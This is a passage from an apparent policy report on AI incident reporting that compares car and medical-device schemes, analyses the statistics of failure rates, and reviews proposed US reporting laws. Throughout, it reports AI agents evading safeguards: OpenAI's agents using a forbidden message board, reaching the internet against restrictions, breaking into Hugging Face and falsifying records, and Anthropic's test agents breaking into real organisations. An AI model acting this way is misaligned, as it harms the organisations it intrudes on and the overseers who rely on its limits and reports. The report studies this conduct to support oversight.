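These add up to about $2.1 million, but losing permission to operate probably hurt Cruise more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked its licence, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Chapman's Associated Press report *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* (2024). State officials have no similar licence to revoke if an AI developer files a misleading report under SB 53.

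NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a September 2024 settlement, also required Cruise to explain how it would make its reports more objective. Cruise had already reviewed its earlier reports and corrected four more, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to add necessary details about the automated system and the incident. It might not have reviewed those four if a woman had not been dragged along a street. Presumably not all other companies' reports have had such a review, so the number of incomplete reports in the data is unknown.

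The General Order covers crashes, so a company does not have to report a conflict in which the car and the pedestrian miss each other. In NHTSA's separate investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of what it called a pedestrian conflict, of which five were collisions with a pedestrian and three caused injury, according to NHTSA's closing summary. NHTSA closed the investigation after Cruise went out of business.

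### The duty to report medical device failures

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a much older scheme that covers all medical devices. *From Bench to Bedside*, a legal study of health AI, notes that makers of AI devices must still report serious injuries and malfunctions.

Under the FDA's medical device reporting rule, a manufacturer must report within 30 days of learning of information that reasonably suggests one of the following:

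- its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury
- its device malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again

The manufacturer has only five working days to report if it must act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

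The malfunction rule is the broader part of the duty because it covers some near misses. If an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose during a test with no patient attached, the maker must report the malfunction. Article 73 and most of California's definition have no equivalent rule.

The rule fits AI less well than it fits pumps. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for strokes on brain scans, and the maker has stated that it finds 90 out of 100. When the software misses a stroke, this may be one of the ten it was expected to miss, and the maker can argue that nothing malfunctioned. But the software might also have become worse since the hospital bought a new scanner, and now be missing 20 in 100. Nobody could tell which from a single missed stroke. The hospital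 would have to compare many scans with the patients' later diagnoses, which the reporting rule does not require.

As with the triage system in the Article 73 example, it's possible that nobody will connect the missed stroke with the software, especially if the radiologist overlooked it too. *From Bench to Bedside* points to a partial remedy in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor an AI device's performance after release. Such monitoring could detect a gradual decline, which reports of individual events cannot.

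### What the device database shows about AI

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE but warns that the reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or whether one device is safer than another. It says that many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the database does not show how often people use each device.

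*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examines how this system handles AI devices, of which the FDA had authorised 950 by August 2024. According to Babic and colleagues, most criticism of medical AI had focused on whether its training data were representative or biased, and few people had examined the reports received after the devices went on sale. They concluded that the existing system was not adequate for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective.

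*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023, found that only 5.2% had any reported adverse event, a lower share than for comparable devices without AI. This does not by itself show that AI devices are safer, because the figure doesn't account for how much each device is used. A device that reads a million scans a year counts the same as one that a single clinic tried and abandoned. A device with no reports may be safe, may be hardly used, or may make errors that its users attribute to themselves.

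The same study found that manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of the devices, a larger share than had a reported adverse event. At least a few devices must have been recalled without a reported event, so the reports missed some faults serious enough to prompt a recall. Those faults may have been found through the maker's own testing.

Reports that concern AI are also difficult to isolate. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, had to search MAUDE by manufacturer and product name. It then sorted the reports using an international list of 27 broad kinds of device problem, one of which covers both conventional programs and AI systems. A crashed program and a wrong prediction can therefore fall under the same heading, though an engineer would deal with them very differently. The study recorded whether anyone had reported each kind of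 problem for a device and, sensibly given the FDA's warning, did not treat the number of reports as a measure of how often the problem occurred.

### Why only the Waymo reports gave a rate

The FDA requires reports of some harmless malfunctions, while NHTSA requires reports only when there is a crash, so a broader duty to report is evidently not enough to produce an incident rate. Waymo's case met several conditions that are missing elsewhere.

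| | Waymo's driverless cars | Level 2 driver assistance | AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to notice a failure | The company, through the car's sensors | The driver, and sometimes the maker | A doctor or patient, if anyone |
| Is the event easy to recognise? | Yes, a collision | Yes, but it may be unclear whether the system was on | Often not, since a wrong result can look like a doctor's error |
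| Is the amount of use public? | Yes, published voluntarily | Not required | Not in the database |
| Is there a human benchmark? | Police reports and road mileage | The same sources, but the driver shares control | Rarely, for the same patients and task |

The missing mileage is the easiest of these gaps to close, because fleet operators already have the figure. NHTSA showed this in its settlement with Cruise, which required the company to report every 90 days how many vehicles it had operated and how many miles they had driven in each postal area, and whether they ran with a safety driver. NHTSA imposed this requirement on one company as part of a penalty and did not add it to the General Order when it revised the order seven months later.

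AI developers differ in the same way as these manufacturers. A company that runs agents on its own servers can log every session and could publish the number of hours its agents worked, as Waymo publishes miles. A company that lets anyone download its model is more like the maker of a car that sends no data back, and may learn of a failure only from a complaint or a newspaper. But even a company that logs every session would find it harder than Waymo to say what counts as an incident. For example, OpenAI's agents used a forbidden message board for weeks before its security team understood what they were doing.

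## Whether incident reports could show how often AI systems fail

AI developers' incident reports would need at least as much support as Waymo's crash reports before anyone could turn them into a failure rate. Records that allow such an estimate, with a known margin of error, are evidence-grade data. They need five things:

- a fixed definition of the event, so that two people reading the same log would count the same failures
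- a measure of exposure, such as sessions or agent-hours, for each kind of use
- a known capture rate, the share of failures that end up as reports
- the version of the system that failed, since an update can change how often it fails
- independent checking of the other four

Public counts of AI incidents are a poor measure of how often AI systems fail. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AI-related incidents had risen 50% year over year, but if AI use doubled over the same period, the rate per use fell by a quarter. The counts also combine very different events. A roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026) covering May to July lists 12 cases of synthetic sexual imagery and 19 of fabricated citations and similar failures in law, policy and journalism, and adding these together doesn't measure the reliability of any system. Even the totals for past years change, because the database keeps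 adding old cases (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

### What engineers ask of software that has never failed

Safety engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, when companies wanted to put existing software into critical machinery based on its record. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, allows for software that is "proven in use". *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out how much failure-free operation such a claim needs. At the standard's strictest level, software that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. To be 95% confident of that, an assessor needs a record of 300 million hours without a failure. One machine would take more than 34,000 years to run that long, so the hours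 have to come from many copies.

Enough failure-free hours alone don't establish that software is reliable. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, over three times what the table requires for the level the client wants. They would still not accept the claim as it stands, because the figures hold only if somebody noticed every failure, the chance of failure stayed constant, and future inputs will have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They insist on "exactly" because some software has a hidden maintenance mode that a particular input switches on. If that input never occurred in the old job but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail regularly despite its perfect record.

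In another of their examples, a developer assured the assessors that its software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors jammed the signals, and the software soon stopped working properly.

Companies do make such claims. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, described evaluating one for the US nuclear regulator. A company and its partner wanted to use their software in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. On the same list, Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, wrote that many of the people who maintain IEC 61508 find its criteria for such claims unsatisfactory in one way or another.

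Frontier models fit the conditions badly. Developers replace them every few months, and users keep finding new tasks for them. Ladkin and Littlewood also require each run to start from the same state, but OpenAI's agents left messages for one another, so one run could affect the next. Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement that the software be deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same input, seems less important here. A chatbot's answers vary at random, but the arithmetic still works if the chance of failure per session stays the same.

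Incident reports can't capture every AI failure, because some go undetected. But the total can still be estimated if the share of failures that get reported is known.

### A clean record and its upper bound

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of *N* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

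(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*N*, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Engineers call 3/*N* the 95% upper bound.

Now suppose that only a share *c* of failures leads to a report, and that every failure has the same chance of being in that share. Each use then produces a report with probability *cp*. The same steps give *cp* ≈ 3/*N*, so the bound becomes *p* ≈ 3/(*cN*). For 100 million uses and no reports, it works out as follows:

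| Share of failures reported (*c*) | Upper bound on the failure rate | The same bound as one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per 100 million uses | 33 million uses |
| 0.1 | 30 per 100 million uses | 3.3 million uses |
| 0.01 | 300 per 100 million uses | 330,000 uses |

If nobody knows *c*, the share of failures that get reported, it could be one in ten thousand or zero, so the reports put no upper bound on the failure rate. The same is true if nobody knows *N*, the number of uses. A clean record might come from 100 million uses or from ten, and after ten uses the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

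A regulator doesn't need the exact reporting rate or number of uses, only a minimum for each. If it can show that a company reports at least a tenth of its failures and that people used the system at least 100 million times, the upper bound of 30 failures per 100 million uses holds.

Estimating a floor for *c* requires failures that investigators have found independently. If they find 29 failures in a company's logs and then learn that the company had reported all of them, they can be 95% confident that it reports at least 90% of such failures. A company with a lower rate would have had less than a 5% chance of reporting all 29. With only five failures, all reported, the floor would be 55%. Because serious failures are rare, investigators would have to rely mostly on minor ones, which a company may well be more willing to report.

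Estimating a failure rate also requires the uses counted to be independent. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board, so the attack is 700 failures if each agent is counted and one if each event is counted. Runs without failures have the same problem, since a thousand runs of one task may test little more than a single run does.

Anthropic's search of its own hacking tests may be the closest thing to reliable data on how often AI agents fail. It found break-ins at real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The number of runs is exact, a break-in is fairly easy to recognise, and Anthropic knew which models it was testing. But the six runs all depended on the same misunderstanding about internet access, so they are hardly independent, and Anthropic did the counting itself. The rate also comes from hacking tests in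 a badly configured environment, so a hospital could learn little from it about an agent that books appointments.

### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

When there is no log to search, comparing two incomplete lists can give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose developers send a regulator 40 reports in a year, hospitals and other users separately report 30 events, and 12 events are on both lists. The developers caught 12 of the users' 30 events, or 40%. If they were equally good at catching all the others, their 40 reports are 40% of the total, which must be about 100:

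40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The lists contain 58 different events between them, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 75 to 145 for the total.

The calculation is valid only if being on one list makes an event neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is often not the case. Suppose there were really 200 events, 100 of them too inconspicuous for developers or users to notice. Developers report 40 of the other 100, users report 30, and 12 appear on both lists by chance. The lists look the same as before, so the estimate is still 100, half the true figure, because the method can't count events that had no chance of being listed.

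Publicity has a similar effect. If a newspaper story prompts both the developer and the user to file, the overlap might rise from 12 to 20, and the estimate would fall to 60. If developers instead file mainly about events their customers haven't noticed, the overlap might be only 4, and the estimate would rise to 300. Matching errors also raise the estimate, so a regulator that failed to recognise three of the 12 shared events would get 133. California's yearly report will be anonymised, so only officials with the full reports could match its cases to another list.

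The two best-known public lists of AI incidents are poorly suited to measuring how often AI systems fail. According to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds its cases in reputable news media, and the AI Incident Database also depends on media coverage. An incident that no journalist hears about is likely to be missing from both. The lists also differ greatly in size. The database had 1,140 incidents in total when the OECD's mostly automated tracker was adding about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

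A better pair would be developers' logs and the records of the organisations that agents break into. Even these wouldn't be entirely separate, since OpenAI connected its agents to the July attack only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

### How little reached investors

There are few direct measurements of how much companies disclose. In one case, OpenAI had made 27 losses of control public but, according to California, admitted 80 to investigators. The most detailed study covers older incidents and a different kind of disclosure, the filings that listed companies make to the SEC.

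In *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Chincholikar and Chawla started with 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026. They could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each matched incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed over the following 12 months, using a method fixed in advance.

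| The closest the filings came to the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They described the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| They described only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| They discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms | 278 | 90.6% |
| They contained nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most of the seven incidents in the first two rows had cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with Cruise. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared. The general language was often only loosely relevant, and it matched both the technology and the harm in just 84 of the 278 cases.

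*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But Chincholikar and Chawla found no matching increase in the disclosure of actual incidents.

The study's result doesn't show whether anyone broke the law. Securities law requires disclosure of what matters to investors, and most of these incidents probably didn't matter to the finances of companies as large as Alphabet or Meta. The study also didn't search earnings calls, websites or unfiled press releases, so some of the 300 missing incidents may have reached investors in another way. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for more than three-quarters of the sample. Removing the five companies with the most incidents lowers the undisclosed share only to 92.5%.

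The percentages make the classification look more certain than it is. An independent second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the legal-consequence row, so the researchers give a range of five to seven.

To check whether their searches had missed any disclosures, they also read every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 undisclosed incidents and found none. That gives a 95% upper bound of about 7.2% on the share they missed. But half of those 40 came from the 22 incidents with nothing related in the filings. Only 20 came from the other 278, and for that group the upper bound is about 14%, or 39 missed disclosures. At that bound, the filings would have covered 46 of the 307 incidents, or 15%, instead of 2.3%. The gap would still be very large, though a good deal less extreme.

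The 2.3% figure is unsuitable as the capture rate in the formula because the study compares two incomplete records. The press had already covered the 307 incidents, and failures that a company dealt with quietly are missing from both records. The figure also comes from a period when the United States had no general duty to report AI incidents. It is best used as Chincholikar and Chawla suggest, as a baseline for judging whether the new duties change anything.

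### What the laws' reports contain

None of the AI laws asks for everything that a failure rate needs, and exposure is missing from all of them.

| | Event definition | Exposure | Capture rate | Version | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Four kinds of harm, some vaguely worded | Not required by the Act | No | Data on the system, in the draft template | The authority can investigate |
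| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, plus cybersecurity breaches | No | No, but signatories must look for incidents | The model involved | The AI Office can evaluate the model |
| California and New York | Four kinds of incident, with "loss of control" undefined | No | No | No | None required |
| OECD framework | Broad, and includes hazards | Four bands of deployment, optional | No | Optional | Supporting material required |

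Illinois, which uses the same incident definition as California and New York, could also roughly estimate what share of incidents developers report if its yearly audits compared developers' internal logs with the reports they filed. The estimate would cover only incidents that developers had noticed.

Most of the event definitions count a failure only if it causes serious harm, which is a bigger problem than their vague wording. A hospital that repaired its backups could therefore cut its reportable incidents to zero even if its AI agents kept deleting the wrong database as often as before.

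The OECD's framework is meant to give countries a common format for mandatory and voluntary reports, but it supplies only part of what is missing. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The date and the system's name and version are optional.

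A reporter can indicate exposure by saying whether the system is in a pilot project or in narrow, broad or widespread deployment. These categories are too coarse for calculating a failure rate. A system in widespread deployment might handle ten thousand requests a day or a billion, and the same number of incidents would give failure rates that differ by a factor of 100,000. The framework doesn't cover the capture rate, the share of incidents that get reported. That is reasonable, since a person reporting one incident can't know how many others went unreported.

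The framework would still help officials match reports. If California, New York and Illinois all recorded the developer, version and date in the same way, officials could see that three reports described one event. A national database would make this even easier. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has called for one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

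New York's new office looks like the best place to start asking developers which version of a system failed and how many agent-hours it had run. Using the office's rule-making power to ask for this would be a much smaller step than widening the definition of an incident.

### A year with no reports

California's first yearly report on critical safety incidents is due in January 2027. Suppose it shows that developers reported none in 2026.

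A count of zero reports in California would be modest evidence that no developer knew of anyone injured because its model escaped control, since developers who conceal a reportable incident risk a fine and exposure by a whistleblower. It would be weaker evidence about deception by models, because the company itself decides whether the risk has materially increased. It would add almost nothing about catastrophes, since an AI-driven attack that killed more than 50 people would be in the news anyway.

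Zero reports would not show that frontier models had behaved well. The same twelve months included Anthropic's three break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face, which a state official judged to be below the reporting threshold.

Nobody could calculate a failure rate per use from the report either, because it won't include how much people used the models. A year with no reported incidents would still put a weak upper limit on how many happen per year. If incidents happen independently and at a steady pace, such a year is compatible with an average of up to three incidents a year if developers report all of them, or 30 if they report only a tenth. A second year with none reported would halve both figures, but only if the pace had stayed the same, which is unlikely because AI agents do more each month.

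A count of zero reported incidents would mean more if each developer also reported how many suspected incidents it had examined. Officials could then check the decisions of a developer that examined 60 suspected cases and found none above the threshold, and could identify developers that examined no cases and so may not have been looking for incidents.

### What one investigated event can show

Wei and Heim put the policy goal first among the seven dimensions of their framework for designing reporting systems. Measuring a failure rate is only one possible goal. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead present reporting as a way for the government to monitor advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI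 risks that can inform later policy. Such evidence can include an explanation of why one system failed.

Incident reports are useful even though they can't yield a failure rate. The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack didn't need to know how many agents OpenAI had run that year to find that the agents had used a shared package store as a message board. Any other developer could read that finding and check its own stores the same afternoon. Similarly, in Ladkin and Littlewood's example, one test with jammed satellite signals exposed a dependency that millions of hours with working signals would never have revealed.

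But the reply depends on somebody investigating, and investigators need some of the same things as statisticians, including the version and the logs. It also helps if they don't work for the company, as outside reviewers showed when they corrected OpenAI's first account. The four facts California requires would not have been enough to start that investigation. An engineer would find the OECD's optional field for steps to reproduce an incident more useful than any of them.

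Investigating incidents isn't enough to determine which of two faults a developer should fix first if nobody knows how often each occurs. It also isn't enough to confirm that a repair worked. If an agent used to delete the wrong database once in every million tasks, the developer would need about three million tasks without a deletion to be 95% confident that the repair had made any difference. If the developer hears about only one deletion in ten, it would need about 30 million tasks without a reported deletion.

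## Proposals to require reports of near misses

Since July 2026, lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways to alert authorities to events like the Hugging Face attack before one injures somebody. Some would shorten reporting deadlines, and others would lower the reporting threshold to include near misses. The most detailed definition of a reportable near miss is in a bill that a Texas congressman introduced about two weeks before the attack began.

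### California's plans

Chen reported that OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", but it isn't clear from that phrase whether OpenAI wanted developers to report more incidents. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one he vetoed in 2024. His order also brought together four experts to recommend changes to the state's AI laws.

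California's recommendations, published on 18 November, would widen incident reporting and cut SB 53's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). For imminent catastrophic risks the deadline would be 24 hours, according to Khaberni's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes to "expand safety incident reporting", a phrase that does not specify which events the state would add.

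That choice matters more than the deadline. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, so a 48-hour deadline would have expired on 22 July, a day after the company's public statement. If the attack wasn't a critical safety incident, no deadline would have applied.

Another recommendation would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, including the staff of outside firms that test models for developers. This could bring in reports that companies don't file.

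*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on carrying out SB 53, is more general. It argues that California must ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. It also lists how to sort that information by urgency among the early choices that will shape the law for years. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

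None of this is law yet. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the state's recommendations, and that he would issue an order the following week so agencies could start preparing (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). The new legislature meets briefly on 7 December, then breaks until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told KALW that he expected lawmakers to take up AI then (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Becerra has promised to write "full incident reporting" into the law.

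### A federal bill that covers near misses

CNA's September explainer quotes the sponsor of a federal bill calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It doesn't name the bill, but its description matches Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477. Moran introduced the bill on 25 June, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* showed no further progress by late August. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Moran, a Republican, would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

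The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), gives a developer seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, counted from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable activity has occurred. The Secretary must require faster reports when there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. Reportable activity includes:

- (A) behaviour in which a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
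- (B) theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model's own attempt to move them without permission
- (C) capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- (D) evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious effects on security or public safety
- (E) capabilities that could materially help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
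- (F) near misses of any of the above
- (G) anything else relating to serious harm that the Secretary adds by regulation

None of these categories requires an injury. Categories (C), (D) and (E) don't require an event either, since a capability the developer discovers in its own tests is enough. Safety engineers would call such capabilities hazards, so the bill covers more than near misses.

Category (F) applies when one of the other activities was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and did not happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. If an employee leaves a model's weights on an unprotected server for a weekend and nobody finds them, category (B) doesn't apply, because nobody stole or tried to steal them. The developer must still report the incident under category (F), because only luck prevented a theft. The developer would not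 have to report it if a firewall had blocked everyone who tried the address.

This is a clever way to limit the number of reports, because developers would not have to report incidents that a safeguard stopped. But officials would then not learn which safeguards work, which is one thing Hoefer hopes a record of incidents could show. The word "only" also lets a developer argue that an incident need not be reported, since luck and safeguards often both play a part in preventing harm.

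The bill would miss ordinary mistakes, such as an agent accidentally deleting a hospital's whole test database, because the agent isn't evading anyone and is using access that the hospital gave it. But the bill's exception for tests is narrow. It covers behaviour only if a test was designed to elicit it, the model isn't in use by customers, and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in use.

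Selecting models by capability fits the bill's purpose better than selecting them by computing power, as SB 53 does. But Commerce can't name an unreleased model it doesn't know about, so it would have to designate models by category.

The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A developer that filed 30 days late could owe $60 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

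### The other proposals and the Hugging Face attack

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill in July, which appears to be the FRONTIER Act. The Act has a 72-hour deadline and four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and Representative Ted Lieu prepared in the same week, would mainly let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would also make companies report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

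S. 5601, a Senate bill of 29 September, would require the Defense Department's largest AI suppliers to notify it within 72 hours of anything that presents an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Anthropic has promoted its own draft bill, under which an outside evaluator, not the developer, would alert the Department of Commerce. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the evaluator would have to do so only if there was a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

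GovAI recommended in September that American states and the EU require reports of near misses, and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also called for better ways of tracing an agent to its developer, which would have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose agent it was.

| Proposal | Deadline and recipient | Would the Hugging Face attack count? |
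|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | 48 hours, to the state | Unclear until lawmakers define the additional events |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 7 days, to Commerce | Yes: agents got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 72 hours, to the federal government | Possibly: three of its four kinds of incident require no harm |
| S. 5601 | 72 hours, to the Defense Department | Only if it posed an acute national security risk |
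| Anthropic's draft bill | 72 hours, from the evaluator to Commerce | Probably not: one company's loss is far below the threshold |
| GovAI's recommendations | Early reports, to state and EU authorities | Yes: they include near misses and models under test |
| NIST's control incident | Voluntary, to NIST and two security agencies | Yes: agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed |

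The Carnegie report lists models gaining access to outside databases as a risk that has become real, so its "serious incidents" would probably include the attack too. OpenAI's phrase "expand safeguards" is too general to test.

H.R. 9477 might have required OpenAI to report before the attack. An internal team saw the agents' forbidden internet access in late May, and that access alone could count as getting around a safeguard. If the seven-day reporting period ran from 26 May, the report would have been due on 2 June, more than five weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This assumes that the team's knowledge counted as OpenAI's and that Commerce had already designated the models.

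### The case for a lower threshold

Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, are far more common than harmful events, perhaps by a factor of 300 in medicine. Suppose an industry has one serious incident and 300 near misses a year, and then makes a repair that halves both. Near misses would fall from about 25 a month to 12 or 13, and engineers would probably notice within two months. If they watched only serious incidents, they would need three years without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. The comparison assumes that companies report the same share of near misses before and after the repair.

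Near misses can also reveal the cause of an accident before it happens. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

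This argument depends on harmless and harmful events having the same causes, which is not always true. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken a falling rate of workplace injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe, although slips and falls have little to do with explosions. A chatbot's invented citation is probably equally weak evidence about whether an agent will break into a hospital's network. An agent getting past its network restrictions to finish a harmless task is much stronger evidence. A near-miss threshold therefore has to select failures of the same kind as the disasters lawmakers want to prevent.

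### Vague triggers and too many reports

California's legislature weakened SB 53 in 2025 partly because companies said they couldn't tell what they would have to report. H.R. 9477 is open to the same complaint. If an agent requests a web page that its developer has blocked, it might be trying to get around a safeguard, or it might be following a broken link. It is even harder to judge whether a capability "could materially enable" a cyberattack, since almost any good programming tool could help a hacker.

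New York's original RAISE Act had this problem too, because it required developers to judge whether an event showed an increased risk of critical harm. A trigger based on something an engineer can see in a log would be easier to apply. For example, a law could require a report whenever an agent gains access to an outside computer system without the owner's permission. That rule would cover the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare portal incident and Anthropic's three intrusions without requiring anyone to estimate risk. It would not cover a model that deceives its developer inside the developer's own systems, so it couldn't be the only trigger.

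The number of reports would depend heavily on which events developers had to report. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control are the best available guide. If ten developers each reported 80 a year, officials would receive 800 reports, or about three every working day, which a small office could read. The total could be far larger if developers had to report every attempt to get around a safeguard. Agents had falsified a record in about 7% of the transcripts that outside reviewers examined after the Hugging Face attack. At that rate, a single test of 10,000 agents would produce about 700 cases.

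Grouping similar incidents would reduce this burden, and the EU's Code of Practice already allows one report to cover several of them. American car regulators instead ask for prompt reports of serious crashes and monthly reports of minor ones. A monthly table of the number of minor events of each kind and the hours the agents ran would suit AI developers well. Officials could read it in minutes, and it would supply some of the information needed to calculate a failure rate.

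### Reports that reveal a weakness

A detailed account of how an agent escaped its restrictions would also show others how to escape them, so a government office that stored such accounts from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. H.R. 9477 exempts reports from public disclosure and gives the Secretary 180 days to set up procedures for protecting them. If Commerce designated models quickly, the first reports could arrive before those procedures are ready.

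This objection is better answered by staging the reports than by not requiring them. A first notice can state that an agent reached the internet from a test environment without saying which software flaw it used, and the developer can add the flaw after fixing it. The objection is harder to meet when several developers have the same flaw, because they need the details while it is still dangerous. GovAI wants the whole industry to learn from each incident, so someone would have to decide each time how much detail to share and when.

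### Reports as evidence against the company

Developers also fear that a candid report will help someone sue or prosecute them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives this fear some support. The complaint's claim that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times is based on what OpenAI itself told state investigators. A lawyer at another company might well conclude that the company should keep its own count of such incidents as low and private as possible.

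But OpenAI gave the figure during a state investigation, not in an incident report, and its earlier silence about most of the cases hadn't protected it. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation, so withholding information carries legal risks too. The lawsuit therefore shows that a company's admissions can become evidence, but not that reporting sooner would have left OpenAI worse off.

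SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but doesn't seem to stop the attorney general from using them in court. H.R. 9477 would go further, barring anyone from using a report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the company that filed it, and barring federal, state and local governments from using the information to bring an enforcement action. The bill makes exceptions for preventing a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty.

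The bill would have shielded OpenAI only in part. It protects the report and material created solely to prepare it, but the company remains liable for anything others can prove from independent evidence. If OpenAI had counted its losses of control only to file reports, the count would be protected. California could still have demanded the agents' logs, because they exist for other reasons, and made its own count.

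The protection may still be too broad, because it would also bar governments from using the reports to "regulate" the company that sent them. Read literally, this means that if an agency learned from ten reports that a developer's test environments leaked, it could not use those reports to impose stricter rules on that developer unless it could show that it was preventing a risk to public safety. The exception would probably cover most such rules, but the company could contest each one.

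### How aviation protects people who report

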